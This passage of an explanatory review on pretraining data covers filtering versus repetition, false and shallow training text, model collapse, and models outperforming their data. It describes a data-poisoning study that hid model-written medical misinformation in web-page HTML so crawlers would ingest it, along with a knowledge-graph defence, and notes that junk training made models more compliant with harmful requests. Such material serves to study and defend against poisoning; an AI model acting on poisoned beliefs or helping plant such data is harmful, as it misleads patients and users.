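*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* offers a small mathematical model of why size matters. Imagine that the training text consists of several tasks, each with its own kind of input, and that a simple linear model has to learn all of them. The model's rank r is the number of independent patterns it can hold. Each pattern has a weight σ², which is larger when the pattern is common and has a strong effect on the output. If the text contains ρ patterns, in order of weight, the smallest possible error is

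σ²ᵣ₊₁ + … + σ²ᵨ + noise.

The best model keeps the r heaviest patterns and gives up the rest.

Suppose that junk supplies one pattern with weight 9 and useful text supplies two, with weights 4 and 1. A model of rank 2 can learn only two patterns, so it does best overall by learning the junk pattern and the stronger useful one. Filtering out the junk lets it learn both useful patterns. A model of rank 3 can learn all three patterns, so it gains nothing from the filter.

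This argument holds only if the inputs of different tasks never overlap, so that the model can always identify the task from the input. It also explains only why junk might become harmless. For the unfiltered pool to do better than the filtered sets, the discarded pages must also have contained something worth learning. That seems likely, because filters this crude also discard good pages.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much junk data harms a model in a more controlled setting. They trained models on short biographies of invented people, with random birth dates, birth cities, universities, subjects and employers. The randomness let them calculate how many bits of knowledge each model had stored. When every fact appeared 1,000 times in training, a model could store about 2 bits per parameter. When every fact appeared 100 times, it stored about 1 bit.

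The researchers then added biographies of 100 million other people, which made up seven eighths of the tokens. Each of these people appeared so rarely that the model learned practically nothing about them. The researchers also made the training run eight times as long, so each useful fact still appeared 100 times.

| Junk (seven eighths of the tokens) | Encounters with each useful fact | Useful knowledge stored, compared with clean text at 100 encounters |
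|---|---|---|
| Biographies of 100 million people | 100 | About 1/20 |
| Biographies of 100 million people | 300 | About 1/3 |
| Biographies of 100 million people | 600 | About 2/3 |
| Biographies of 100 million people | 1,000 | About 3/4 |
| Biographies of the same 1,000 people, over and over | 100 | No loss |
| Biographies of 100 million people, with a label on the useful ones | 100 | About 1/2 |
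| Biographies of 100 million people, with a label on the useful ones | 300 | No loss |

In the worst case, junk in the training data cuts the useful knowledge stored by a model with 100 million parameters from about 100 million bits to about 5 million. The loss is much smaller for facts that appear often in the data. A model trained on the real web would learn the capital of France despite almost any amount of junk, but it might not learn a fact that only a few dozen pages mention.

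The label was a single special token at the start of each useful biography. The model could learn from training alone that the label marked good text, because the text that followed it was repeated and therefore worth storing. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the label to a website's name at the top of a page and recommend adding such names to all pretraining text. A developer could then keep doubtful pages while giving the model a way to separate them from the rest.

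The label result also helps explain why random strings did so little damage in the Stanford experiments. A model can recognise "xkk jhkqfm" as gibberish from a few letters. Allen-Zhu and Li's junk had exactly the same form as the useful text, so the model couldn't tell them apart without the label. Real web junk lies between these extremes. A cookie notice is easy to recognise, but a page of invented product reviews is much harder.

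Knowledge may not increase smoothly with model size, either. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed text dense in facts with ordinary web text and found that the amount of knowledge a model picks up can jump once the model's size, or the share of dense text, passes a threshold. Testing a model just below such a threshold would understate how much a slightly larger one could learn from the same data.

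### Why repeating a small clean set stops paying

A developer who has thrown away 98 per cent of the web can train on the remaining 2 per cent many times. In the simplest model of repetition, the second pass over n tokens is worth δn fresh tokens, the third δ²n and so on, where δ is less than 1, so the total can never exceed n / (1 − δ). If δ were 0.8, for example, endless repetition would be worth 5n fresh tokens. The 14 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline in the Stanford experiment would then be equivalent to at most 70 million fresh ones, about a tenth of the unfiltered pool.

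Even the formula's prediction is too optimistic for long runs. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that loss began to rise after too many repeats, rather than levelling off as the formula predicts. By then the model is memorising its training text, and further passes make it worse at predicting any other text.

Muennighoff and colleagues set out the usual rule in 2023: up to about four passes are nearly as good as fresh text, further passes bring noticeable gains until about the sixteenth, and by the fortieth the gains have ended. That rule applies when the model repeats everything it reads. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, trained more than 2,000 models on mixtures in which only a scarce part repeats and ordinary web text supplies the rest. With h as the scarce part's share of the mixture,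 the number of passes over it is

r = h × (all training tokens) / (unique scarce tokens).

In such mixtures the best number of passes rose to between 15 and 20, because the steady supply of fresh text kept the models from overfitting. Larger models overfitted sooner, but reached a lower loss before overfitting.

Sedova and colleagues also tested directly whether a developer should repeat the best text or accept some that is slightly worse. They ranked web documents with DCLM's quality classifier and used either a narrow or a wider selection from the top as the scarce part of the training mixture. The top 1 per cent held 26 million tokens and the top 20 per cent held 982 million. In a run of 30 billion tokens with a tenth of the mixture reserved for this text, a model would train on the top 1 per cent about 115 times and the top 20 per cent about three times. By the end of such runs, the top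 10 per cent gave a best loss of 2.33, against 2.80 for the top 1 per cent. In shorter runs, up to about 5 billion tokens, the top 5 per cent had been the best choice. The top 1 per cent did worse even though the researchers measured loss on the classifier's reference text, which should have favoured the strictest selection.

Recent work disagrees about how to predict the right number of passes over the training data. In Sedova and colleagues' experiments, it depended on the amount of unique text, the training budget and the size of the model. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026), which covers code, mathematics, Wikipedia and medical text, found that the amount of unique text hardly mattered, and recommends finding the number with a small model trained on the same number of tokens per parameter. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) found that extra passes do less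 harm when there is more unique text per parameter. These results may be compatible, since the studies hold different things fixed. All three still describe a limit beyond which more passes over a small clean set add little.

The limit already affects large models. DCLM-Baseline contains about 3.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 20 trillion tokens, or more than five passes through the set. Developers often train for much longer than that rule suggests, because a smaller model with more training is cheaper to run. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues expect the small size of heavily filtered sets to become a practical constraint as budgets grow.

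### Why both results can be right

In the crossed experiment, a model at the largest budget would train on about 6 billion tokens. Even the smallest collection, OpenWebText, held 9 billion, so the models probably never had to repeat much text, and a collection could discard most of the web without running short. When training steps are limited and text is plentiful, training on good pages helps more than training on bad ones. The Stanford researchers, by contrast, trained their models for up to 100 billion tokens on a pool of 670 million. When a filter left only 14 million tokens, the model had to train on the same pages thousands of times.

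So better text does make a more capable model for a given amount of computation, as long as there is enough of it. The advantage shrinks as training grows relative to the supply of text, and it can eventually reverse. This also means that there is no fixed order of datasets from worst to best. Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 2,000 models on 23 versions of Common Crawl text and fitted the usual formula for loss,

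L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ,

to each version, where N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens and the other letters are constants to be estimated. A low A or B helps at every scale, while a high α or β makes the loss fall faster as models and datasets grow. Changes to the data often improved one and worsened the other, so the curves crossed: the best dataset for a small model was not always the best for a large one. The winner also depended on whether parameters, tokens or computation were the scarce resource.

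This is a problem for the standard method of testing a filter on small models. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) describes how a small trial may use a clean dataset only once, while the full run, with the same proportions in the mixture, repeats it many times. The trial then measures the value of fresh clean text, although the full model will be trained on repeated clean text. The same doubt applies to extending the twelvefold gain to models that use tens of millions of times as much computation.

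Developers still have reason to filter, though. The Stanford researchers expect filters to remain important while computation is the bottleneck, which they project it will be for some years. The evidence fits a looser filter better than none. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model trained largely on English and Korean web text, shows one compromise. In the first stage of training, the developers used 3.68 trillion unique tokens of English web text, or 40 per cent of the roughly 9.1 trillion they had, and 1.12 trillion of Korean, or 82 per cent of about 1.37 trillion. They therefore filtered the scarcer language much less strictly. For a short final stage, they raised the quality threshold and used only 0.22 trillion English tokens and 0.06 trillion Korean ones. The report attributes the revised filters to a tighter computation budget, and strict filtering should help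 most when computation is limited.

### Mixture-of-experts models, synthetic text and post-training

Neither experiment covers mixture-of-experts models, which many developers now use for their largest systems. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so it can have many more parameters than it uses at each step. It is unclear whether this helps with junk text. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments on clean biographies, a model with 32 experts per layer stored only 1.3 times less knowledge per parameter than an ordinary model after seeing each fact 1,000 times. That suggests mixture-of-experts models have plenty of capacity for extra text. But they could also use that capacity to memorise, and *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) found that they overfit more to repeated data than ordinary models do.

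*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* is the closest thing so far to an independent test of the Stanford result. Its researchers mixed DCLM-Baseline with the unfiltered pool in five proportions, from all filtered to all unfiltered. Training once on unfiltered text worked better than training many times on the same strictly filtered text, which agrees with *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. However, models got consistently worse as the unfiltered share rose, and ordinary models with at least half unfiltered text may even have suffered more from repetition. Junk text itself therefore probably does little to prevent memorising. The unfiltered pool helps by providing more distinct text, and the researchers think a moderately strict filter with a moderate number of repeats would probably work better than either extreme.

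Synthetic text, which a language model writes or rewrites, could increase the supply of clean text. Ardalani and colleagues found that mixing rewritten and natural web pages worked better than using either alone, and that the best ratio changed as models grew. Synthetic text's effect on the crossing point depends on why unfiltered text helps. If it helps because the discarded pages contain useful information, the Stanford researchers expect synthetic text to delay the crossing but not prevent it. If it helps mainly because junk prevents memorising, clean synthetic text might prevent memorising better, and there would be much less reason to keep the junk.

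Both experiments also stopped at the end of pretraining, where the crossed experiment measured multiple-choice scores and the Stanford one mostly measured loss. A model trained on the whole web might reach the same loss as one trained on a filtered part of it and still respond differently to post-training. According to the paper on the crossed experiment, much of the progress of the past two years has come from reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. It is still an open question how much the choice of pretraining text matters once a model has had a great deal of such practice.

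## Which kinds of bad text do harm?

Most of the junk that large models tolerated in the Stanford experiments was irrelevant to anything a user would ask. A page of random strings doesn't compete with useful pages to shape a model's answer, because no question resembles the start of such a page. But a page that states "The capital of France is Copenhagen" begins exactly as a correct page would, so it competes with correct pages. The Stanford researchers expect a model to learn the wrong capital if it reads enough pages like this.

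*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* describes the difference between irrelevant and misleading text in statistical terms. Let x be the text so far and y what comes next. Irrelevant text changes p(x), how often each kind of context appears in training. Misleading text changes p(y | x), what tends to follow a given context. A large model can learn an extra kind of context without losing the others, but it has only one set of probabilities for each context, so misleading text changes its predictions there.

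Suppose that 90 of every 100 pages continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and the other 10 with "Copenhagen". If the model gives "Paris" the probability p and "Copenhagen" the rest, its average loss is

−0.9 ln p − 0.1 ln(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 0.9. A program that always picks the likeliest token then writes "Paris" every time, while one that samples in proportion to the probabilities writes "Copenhagen" about once in ten attempts. A minority of false pages may therefore do little damage.

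False pages do more damage when their errors are consistent with each other. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), researchers trained small models on correct and false answers in equal parts. When all the false answers followed one wrong rule, the models preferred the correct answer in 47 per cent of comparisons, about the same as guessing. With two competing wrong rules the figure rose to 79 per cent, and with three to 83 per cent. It rose because the false answers split their share of the probability between them. The correct answers still received less than half of the probability, so the models had not become better at recognising the truth. By this reasoning, a popular mistake repeated on many pages, such as taking antibiotics for a cold, is more dangerous than the same number of unrelated mistakes.

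### How often web pages contradict the right answer

The Stanford researchers checked how much actively misleading text Common Crawl contains. They searched it for pages with keywords from MMLU questions and had GPT-5 mini, a language model from OpenAI, judge whether each page supported or refuted the correct answer. The table gives the average number of pages per question.

| MMLU subject | Support | Refute | Related, but neither | Unrelated |
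|---|---|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 | 13.22 | 7.50 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 | 10.14 | 17.41 |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 | 11.07 | 13.40 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 | 14.30 | 11.23 |

Of the pages that took a side, at most 8 per cent were wrong. This fits the finding that large models did well on unfiltered text, but the check covered only four of MMLU's 57 subjects, and the researchers looked for subjects with very rare keywords. People who write about medical genetics online probably know more about it than people who write about colds know about antibiotics. Even when the average error rate is low, most pages could be wrong on a few questions. The researchers expect that a model trained on unfiltered text will, in rare cases, learn something false.

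The number of pages about a fact doesn't settle whether a model will learn it. In the experiments in *Rewriting History* (2025), adding training documents about a fact generally helped a model to learn it and removing them generally hindered learning, but neither worked every time. A model trained only on accurate text would still make errors, so a false answer doesn't prove that the model read a false page. According to the analysis in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

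### False medical text

A very small amount of false text can do harm when it concentrates on a few subjects. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Alber and colleagues simulated an attack on the Pile, the mixed collection from the previous section, by inserting medical misinformation written by a language model. NYU Langone, the hospital system where they carried out the work, describes a significantly greater risk of medical harm when as little as 0.001 per cent of the training data was false, but doesn't give a rate of harmful answers. In a collection of a trillion tokens, 0.001 per cent would be 10 million tokens.

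The most popular open benchmarks for medical models failed to detect the corrupted models, probably because such benchmarks contain few questions about any one treatment. The share of false text in the whole training collection is also a poor measure of the danger. A model learns about an operation mainly from pages about that operation, and false pages that make up a tiny fraction of the collection could be a large fraction of the pages on that topic.

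One of the team's examples was a fabricated study on the safety of opening the skull without anaesthesia. An attacker could hide such an article in a web page's HTML, where people wouldn't see it but a crawler could collect it. As a defence, the team compared models' answers with a knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships. In a simulation, this check caught 91.9 per cent of the malicious content.

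### What a model does with a false belief

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, compared false training text with true text that was otherwise the same. They further trained eight models on statements that named either the real capital of a country or a wrong one, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". After training on 1,000 false statements per country, the models preferred the wrong capital in 96 to 100 per cent of direct comparisons.

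In a separate test with a 9-billion-parameter model, training on false capitals lowered the score on MMLU, a general benchmark, by 4.39 points. Training on the true capitals lowered it almost as much, and the 0.31-point difference could easily be due to chance. Without this comparison, an evaluator might have blamed the false statements for a loss that came mostly from the extra training.

Answers to direct questions also failed to predict how the models would use their false beliefs. In a guessing game, a model answered seven yes-or-no questions about a country's capital, such as whether it was among four named cities, and a fixed program used the answers to pick one of eight cities. The program chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often after false training than after true training. Its overall accuracy fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points, partly because it can pick a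 third city when some answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one.

Correcting the facts didn't always repair these decisions. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on false statements in place of true ones, then on the true capitals. The model then preferred the right capital in at least 96 per cent of direct comparisons, but the program chose the right card only 10.8 per cent of the time, slightly below chance. Without the earlier false training, accuracy after the same correction was 88.4 per cent. When the false statements had been mixed with true ones, as they usually would be on the web, it was 82.7 per cent. Both results come from a single model, so the size of the effect could be quite different in others.

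Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. During Australia's bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people, of whom 24 faced charges over deliberately lit fires. The researchers trained a model on text in which such posts made up 1.76 per cent of the tokens, then asked it for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. Of its 36 answers, 15 included the claim that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. The count varied widely across the three training runs on the false posts, with 5, 2 and 8 such claims in 12 answers each.

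Only seven of the 15 false answers gave the number 183. The researchers also varied the number and the wording separately. When the training passages said "arrests for arson" but gave the correct number, 24, the model made the false claim in 58 per cent of its answers. It never made the claim after training on passages that gave the wrong number but described the charges correctly. A filter or evaluation that looks only for the false figure would therefore miss much of the damage.

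A model can sometimes keep false text separate from its other beliefs. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model on false documents, each preceded by a tag stating the false fact. The model learned to accept the fact when the tag was present. Whether it also believed the fact without the tag depended on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model's parameters. At the lowest of three rates, the model's beliefs without the tag didn't change, but at both higher rates the false belief spread to prompts without the tag. At the lowest rate, then, the tag helped the model recognise false text, much as the label in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments helped a model recognise useful text.

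### Short and popular posts

Text can also be bad because it is shallow. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested whether training on trivial social-media posts makes models worse at reasoning. "Brain rot" is a popular name for the mental decline that people blame on too much trivial online content. The researchers used a million public posts from Twitter, now X, and defined junk in two ways.

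Under the engagement definition, a junk post had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total. The control posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. Under the quality definition, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, sorted the posts by content. Conspiracy theories, clickbait and boasts about perfect holidays counted as junk, and accurate or thoughtful posts served as the control. Its labels matched those of three human annotators in 76 per cent of cases.

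Each set of posts contained 1.22 million tokens. The researchers took four models that had already been through post-training, trained them on the posts for three passes, and then gave them instruction training on 5,000 examples. The table shows results on two tests for the engagement definition. In the first, ARC-Challenge, models answer school science questions after being told to think step by step. In the second, they identify the most common words in a long text. "Before" refers to models that had the instruction training but were not trained on the posts.

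| Model | Science: before | Science: control | Science: junk | Common words: before | Common words: control | Common words: junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 | 91.8 | 83.7 | 52.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.1 | 88.0 | 83.5 | 98.9 | 91.0 | 80.6 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 43.3 | 38.1 | 31.4 | 59.9 | 47.5 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 89.9 | 90.3 | 86.4 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.1 |

The paper's best-known results, the drops from 72.1 to 57.2 and from 83.7 to 52.3, are for Llama 3 8B alone. Training on junk gave worse results than training on control posts in every row, but the other models lost less than Llama did. Qwen3 4B lost about four points on the science questions and almost nothing on the common-words test.

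The damage to Llama grew with the share of junk. When junk was defined by engagement, Llama's science score was 71.2 with 20 per cent junk, 69.3 with 50 per cent and 64.1 with 80 per cent. Junk defined by quality did less harm. Training on nothing else lowered the score from 76.6 to 67.7, but replacing a fifth of the junk with good posts removed the loss.

Llama's most common failure was to skip its reasoning. After training on junk, it got 501 of the 1,172 science questions wrong. GPT-4o mini sorted these failures and classed about 75 per cent as answers given without any reasoning. In another 12 per cent, Llama had made no plan or left out some of its steps. A model just trained on thousands of very short posts might write shorter answers, so the researchers tested whether Llama had become unable to reason or had only stopped doing it.

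The researchers first showed the model a list of the faults in its answer and asked it to try again. When the junk-trained model wrote the criticism itself, it skipped fewer steps but made even more errors than it did without self-criticism. When GPT-4o mini wrote the criticism, the rate of skipped reasoning returned almost to normal after six rounds, and many more answers were right. Neither result proves whether the junk-trained model had kept its reasoning ability. GPT-4o mini also pointed out errors of fact and logic, which may explain the improvement, and self-criticism may have failed because a small model can be a poor critic of its own work.

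Retraining helped only partly. Xing and colleagues increased the instruction training from 5,000 to 50,000 examples, which together held 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. They also tried further training on ordinary web text and on the control posts, but both worked less well. Before the repairs, the model scored 20.0 points below the original on the science questions and 22.9 points below on the full set of long-text tests. The best repaired models were still 17.3 and 9 points below, so retraining restored much of the skill with long texts but little of the science score. The researchers conclude that the damage is persistent at the scales they tested, but those scales are modest. The ordinary web text came to at most 2.4 million tokens, compared with the trillions used in pretraining.

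### How much of the decline was due to junk?

Because the engagement definition compares short posts with long ones, length alone could have caused the decline. The researchers repeated the Llama experiment with each criterion separately. Short posts lowered the science score by 10.0 points compared with long ones, and popular posts lowered it by 16.6 compared with unpopular ones. On the long-text tests, short posts did more harm, lowering the score by 16.9 points, compared with 13.7 for popular posts. Length therefore explains a large part of the result but not all of it. It isn't clear what makes popular posts harmful. The posts that were both short and popular had a more negative tone than the controls, but the researchers don't claim that this caused the decline.

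The extra training also changed the models even without junk. For Llama, the researchers compared several kinds of text in equal amounts:

| Text in the extra training | Science questions | Long-text tests | Risk score for harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Long, unpopular posts | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| Ordinary web text (C4) | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
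| Short, popular posts | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Llama lost 10.6 points on the science questions after training on ordinary web text, more than half of the 20.0 points it lost after training on junk. The long-text result is better evidence that junk does harm, since Llama lost only 3.6 points there with ordinary web text and 22.9 with junk. Random posts were nearly as damaging on that test, which suggests that much of the harm comes from tweets in general.

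The results on conduct also need careful reading. A higher risk score means the model complied more with harmful requests. Texas A&M's *AI models can get brain rot, too* (2026), a press release from one of the universities involved, gives the example of a model that refused to explain how to tarnish someone's reputation before it was trained on junk, but recommended spreading lies and gossip afterwards. However, when junk was defined by quality, training on the good posts raised Llama's risk score from 61.4 to 83.8, and training on the junk posts raised it only slightly more, to 84.4. Llama's score for psychopathy on a personality questionnaire rose from 2.2 to 39.7 after training on the long, unpopular posts, and to 75.7 after training on the short, popular ones. The corresponding scores for Qwen2.5 7B were 0.5, 0.3 and 1.1, so this effect may be specific to Llama.

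Most of the models in the study are also small. The researchers tested one large model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 70B, and its score on ARC-Challenge fell from 57.8 to 52.7 after training on junk. They compared it only with the original model, so some or all of that loss could come from the extra training itself. The smaller models' results are good evidence that training on tweets can damage a finished model, but weaker evidence that the shallowness of the posts causes the damage.

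### Text written by other models

Language models generate a growing share of the text on the web. This text may be clear, correct and polite, but training on it may reduce the variety of what later models write. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes "model collapse", a process in which each model trains on the previous model's output and reflects the original text less and less accurately. Rare things disappear first. In the late stage, the output has little variety and hardly resembles the original.

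Take 1,000 sentences by people about churches, of which exactly one mentions an unusual kind of tower. Suppose a model learns these proportions perfectly and writes 1,000 new sentences, and the next model trains only on those. The chance that none of the new sentences mentions the tower is

(1 − 1/1,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

If the tower is missing, no later model can bring it back. If it has survived, the risk of losing it in the next generation is similar. The chance that it is gone is about 73 per cent after five generations and about 84 per cent after ten. A common statement, found in 100 of the 1,000 sentences, would almost certainly still be there. None of the models makes a mistake, so the loss comes entirely from taking a limited sample each time.

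Language models also make mistakes, and later models trained on their output learn those mistakes. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text and had it write a replacement for the whole training set. They then fine-tuned the next model on that replacement and repeated the process over several generations. When they kept none of the original text, later models became worse at predicting real Wikipedia articles. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the fifth-generation model wrote about something translated into more than 100 languages.

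The usual reply is that developers don't throw away the text people have written. In the church example, suppose that 100 of the 1,000 sentences in each generation are a fresh sample of human writing. If the tower has vanished, it has about a 10 per cent chance of returning in each generation. If developers instead keep all the original sentences and add the machine-written ones, the tower can't vanish from the training set, although it becomes a smaller part of it.

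Shumailov and colleagues' own experiment supports the reply. When they kept a random 10 per cent of the original text in every generation, performance declined only slightly, although the extra training may explain part of this, since these models trained for ten passes instead of five. Both versions of the experiment were harsher than normal practice in one respect, because the models generated their text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so tends to leave out unusual ones.

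Ardalani and colleagues found in 2026 that a mixture of natural and rewritten web pages works better than either alone, which also suggests that machine-written text is not harmful in itself. But a model that rewrites a page starts from a person's facts, while a model that writes freely has only its own memory to draw on. The open web contains both kinds of text, usually unlabeled. The Stanford experiments provide little evidence about this, because their text dates from before 2023 and probably contains little machine-written material. The researchers consider it unclear whether a larger share would be harmful.

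### Why the timing may matter

In the Stanford experiments, large models did better when trained on a pool made up mostly of poor pages. In Xing and colleagues' experiments, 1.22 million tokens of tweets were enough to damage a model that had already been trained. The same tweets would make up about 0.0001 per cent of the text in a pretraining run of a trillion tokens. The Stanford experiments mainly measured loss, while Xing and colleagues mainly measured reasoning and conduct, which may explain some of the contrast. The point in training at which the models saw the bad text probably explains some of it too, but this is an inference, since neither study tried the same junk at different points of one training run.

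Pretraining mixes junk with other text. A model can therefore learn to predict short, excited text only where the context looks like a tweet, since predicting it in encyclopedia articles or court rulings would raise the model's loss. If the model is later trained only on tweets, a general shift towards short answers does not raise its loss. No further pretraining follows to reverse the shift, and a few thousand instruction examples may be too few to restore habits that its developers instilled with much more training.

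Several results fit this explanation. Replacing a fifth of the low-quality posts with good ones removed their effect on Llama's science score. Ordinary web text also did damage when it came last in training. At a tenth of the usual learning rate, the gap between junk and control on the long-text tests shrank from 18.7 points to 4.3. Developers also report that a small amount of fine-tuning on a narrow subject can make a model behave badly well outside that subject.

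Mixing and timing probably offer less protection against false statements. Ordinary text shows a model how to write at length, but it rarely mentions any particular false claim, so it does little to correct one. Tian and Rizoiu took models that had learned false capitals for some countries and trained them further on text that didn't mention those countries. Afterwards, the models gave the false capital on 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121.

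## Can a model do better than the text it learned from?

People often say that a model can be no better than its data, and for a perfect imitator this is provable. Suppose that k people wrote the training text and that each is equally likely to be the author of any passage. After a context x, a perfect imitator gives a continuation y the average of the authors' probabilities:

f̄(y | x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y | x).

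If a program samples from the model in proportion to these probabilities, the model's expected score on a test is the average of the authors' scores. For example, if the authors would score 50, 60 and 70 per cent, the model's expected score is 60 per cent. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Transcendence* and also show a way around it. The proof assumes that the program samples in proportion to the probabilities, that the model is trained on the authors' text as they wrote it, and that it learns only by imitation. Developers can change any of these conditions.

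### A chess model that outplayed its teachers

Chess is a good way to test the claim because players have numerical ratings. Zhang and colleagues trained models with 50 million parameters on games from Lichess, a free chess site. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The training data listed each game's moves as text and did not include the rules, pictures of the board or the players' ratings.

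The researchers then rated each model by having it play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three levels of difficulty. The models trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 reached a rating of about 1500, but only at a low sampling temperature.

Temperature, written τ, controls how strongly the model favours likely continuations. The model raises every probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that in some position 40 per cent of players find the good move, 30 per cent make one blunder and 30 per cent make another. At τ = 1 the model plays the good move 40 per cent of the time. At τ = 0.1 it does so about 90 per cent of the time, and at 0.001, the lowest setting in the experiment, it practically always does, as if the players had voted on the move.

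Most of the benefit came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature of the weakest model raised its estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits how weak players often lose, by playing sensibly until they make one serious mistake. Different players make their mistakes at different moments, so the vote removes them.

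The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play above that rating. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated one in the same way. The moves in the 1500 model's training games also varied less, at least in the common positions where the researchers could measure this. They warn that their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions human experts couldn't.

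### Scattered mistakes and shared ones

Voting helps only if the voters tend to be right. Imagine five judges who decide independently between two answers, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right. The probability that at least three are right is

0.6⁵ + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² ≈ 0.68,

so the majority does better than any one judge. Now suppose the question involves a common misconception, and each judge has only a 40 per cent chance of being right. The majority is then right about 32 per cent of the time, which is worse than a single judge. Adding judges makes both effects stronger. With 101 judges, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time in the first case and 2 per cent in the second.

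*Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version of this. As the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of questions on which a typical voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If 30 per cent of questions involve a misconception of this kind, the error rate approaches 30 per cent rather than zero.

When there are more than two possible answers, the correct one can win with much less than half the votes, as long as the wrong votes are spread across the other answers. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with facts about fictional people and places. It simulated 100 experts who each knew only 20 per cent of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on the experts' writing answered over 80 per cent of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. When it instead sampled its answers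 at τ = 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20 per cent.

Real models often make the same mistakes, so a majority vote can't always correct them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions and found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the majority answer was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

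Even unanimous agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right when answers tend to share errors. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical questions on which eight candidate answers from language models all agreed. Between 13 and 22 per cent of the unanimous answers were wrong on three sets of questions, and 79 per cent were wrong on a much harder set. Telling the models to play devil's advocate didn't overturn any of the 746 unanimous answers the researchers tried it on, but showing them retrieved evidence against their answer overturned 14 to 26.5 per cent of the wrong answers and only 3.3 to 5.5 per cent of the right ones.

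A model can sometimes avoid a shared mistake by learning mostly from people who know the subject. The proof at the start of this section assumed that every author is equally likely to write about everything, but lawyers write more about law than other people do. Abreu and colleagues simulated experts who each knew only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts. When there were enough experts and each wrote mainly about what they knew, the model came close to perfect accuracy. Experts probably write a larger share of the text about contract law than of the text about colds, because almost everyone has an opinion on colds.

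Models can also combine facts from different sources, even if no single author knew them all. If one page gives a composer's birthplace and another names the river that runs through that town, a model might work out which river runs through the composer's birthplace. In Abreu and colleagues' experiments, a model answered 34 per cent of such questions correctly, compared with 20 per cent for a simple shortcut based on which words occur together. Accuracy rose above 60 per cent when the model wrote down the intermediate fact first. The models were small and the facts simple, but the experiments show a model answering questions whose answers were not in any single source.

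### Rewriting poor pages

Developers can also improve the text before a model learns from it. Su and colleagues took the web pages with the lowest quality scores, 403 billion tokens in all, and had a 12-billion-parameter model rewrite them in the style of Wikipedia. They gave the model short passages because it left out too much detail when rewriting long ones. The rewritten text came to 336 billion tokens.

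The researchers trained two models with 8 billion parameters on the same mixture of text, except that one model got the original poor pages and the other got rewritten versions. Rewriting raised the average score on ten tests from 52.5 to 54.0. The score on a test of everyday common sense rose from 36.9 to 41.6, but the MMLU score fell from 48.2 to 47.1. Su and colleagues suggest that the MMLU score may have fallen because the rewriting introduced misinformation. This is a guess, since they didn't check the rewritten pages for accuracy or compare them with the originals, and a difference of one point could also be chance.

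*From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a small model built mainly for German, reports a similar benefit from rewriting. The researchers used another model to turn 84 billion tokens of weak pages into passages that read like textbooks, children's textbooks or blogs. Models trained only on the rewritten text did about as well as models trained on pages that had scored higher to begin with. The rewritten text was shorter, and the researchers think it probably lost repetitive and colloquial material. Losing colloquial material would matter to a developer who wants a model to understand how people talk.

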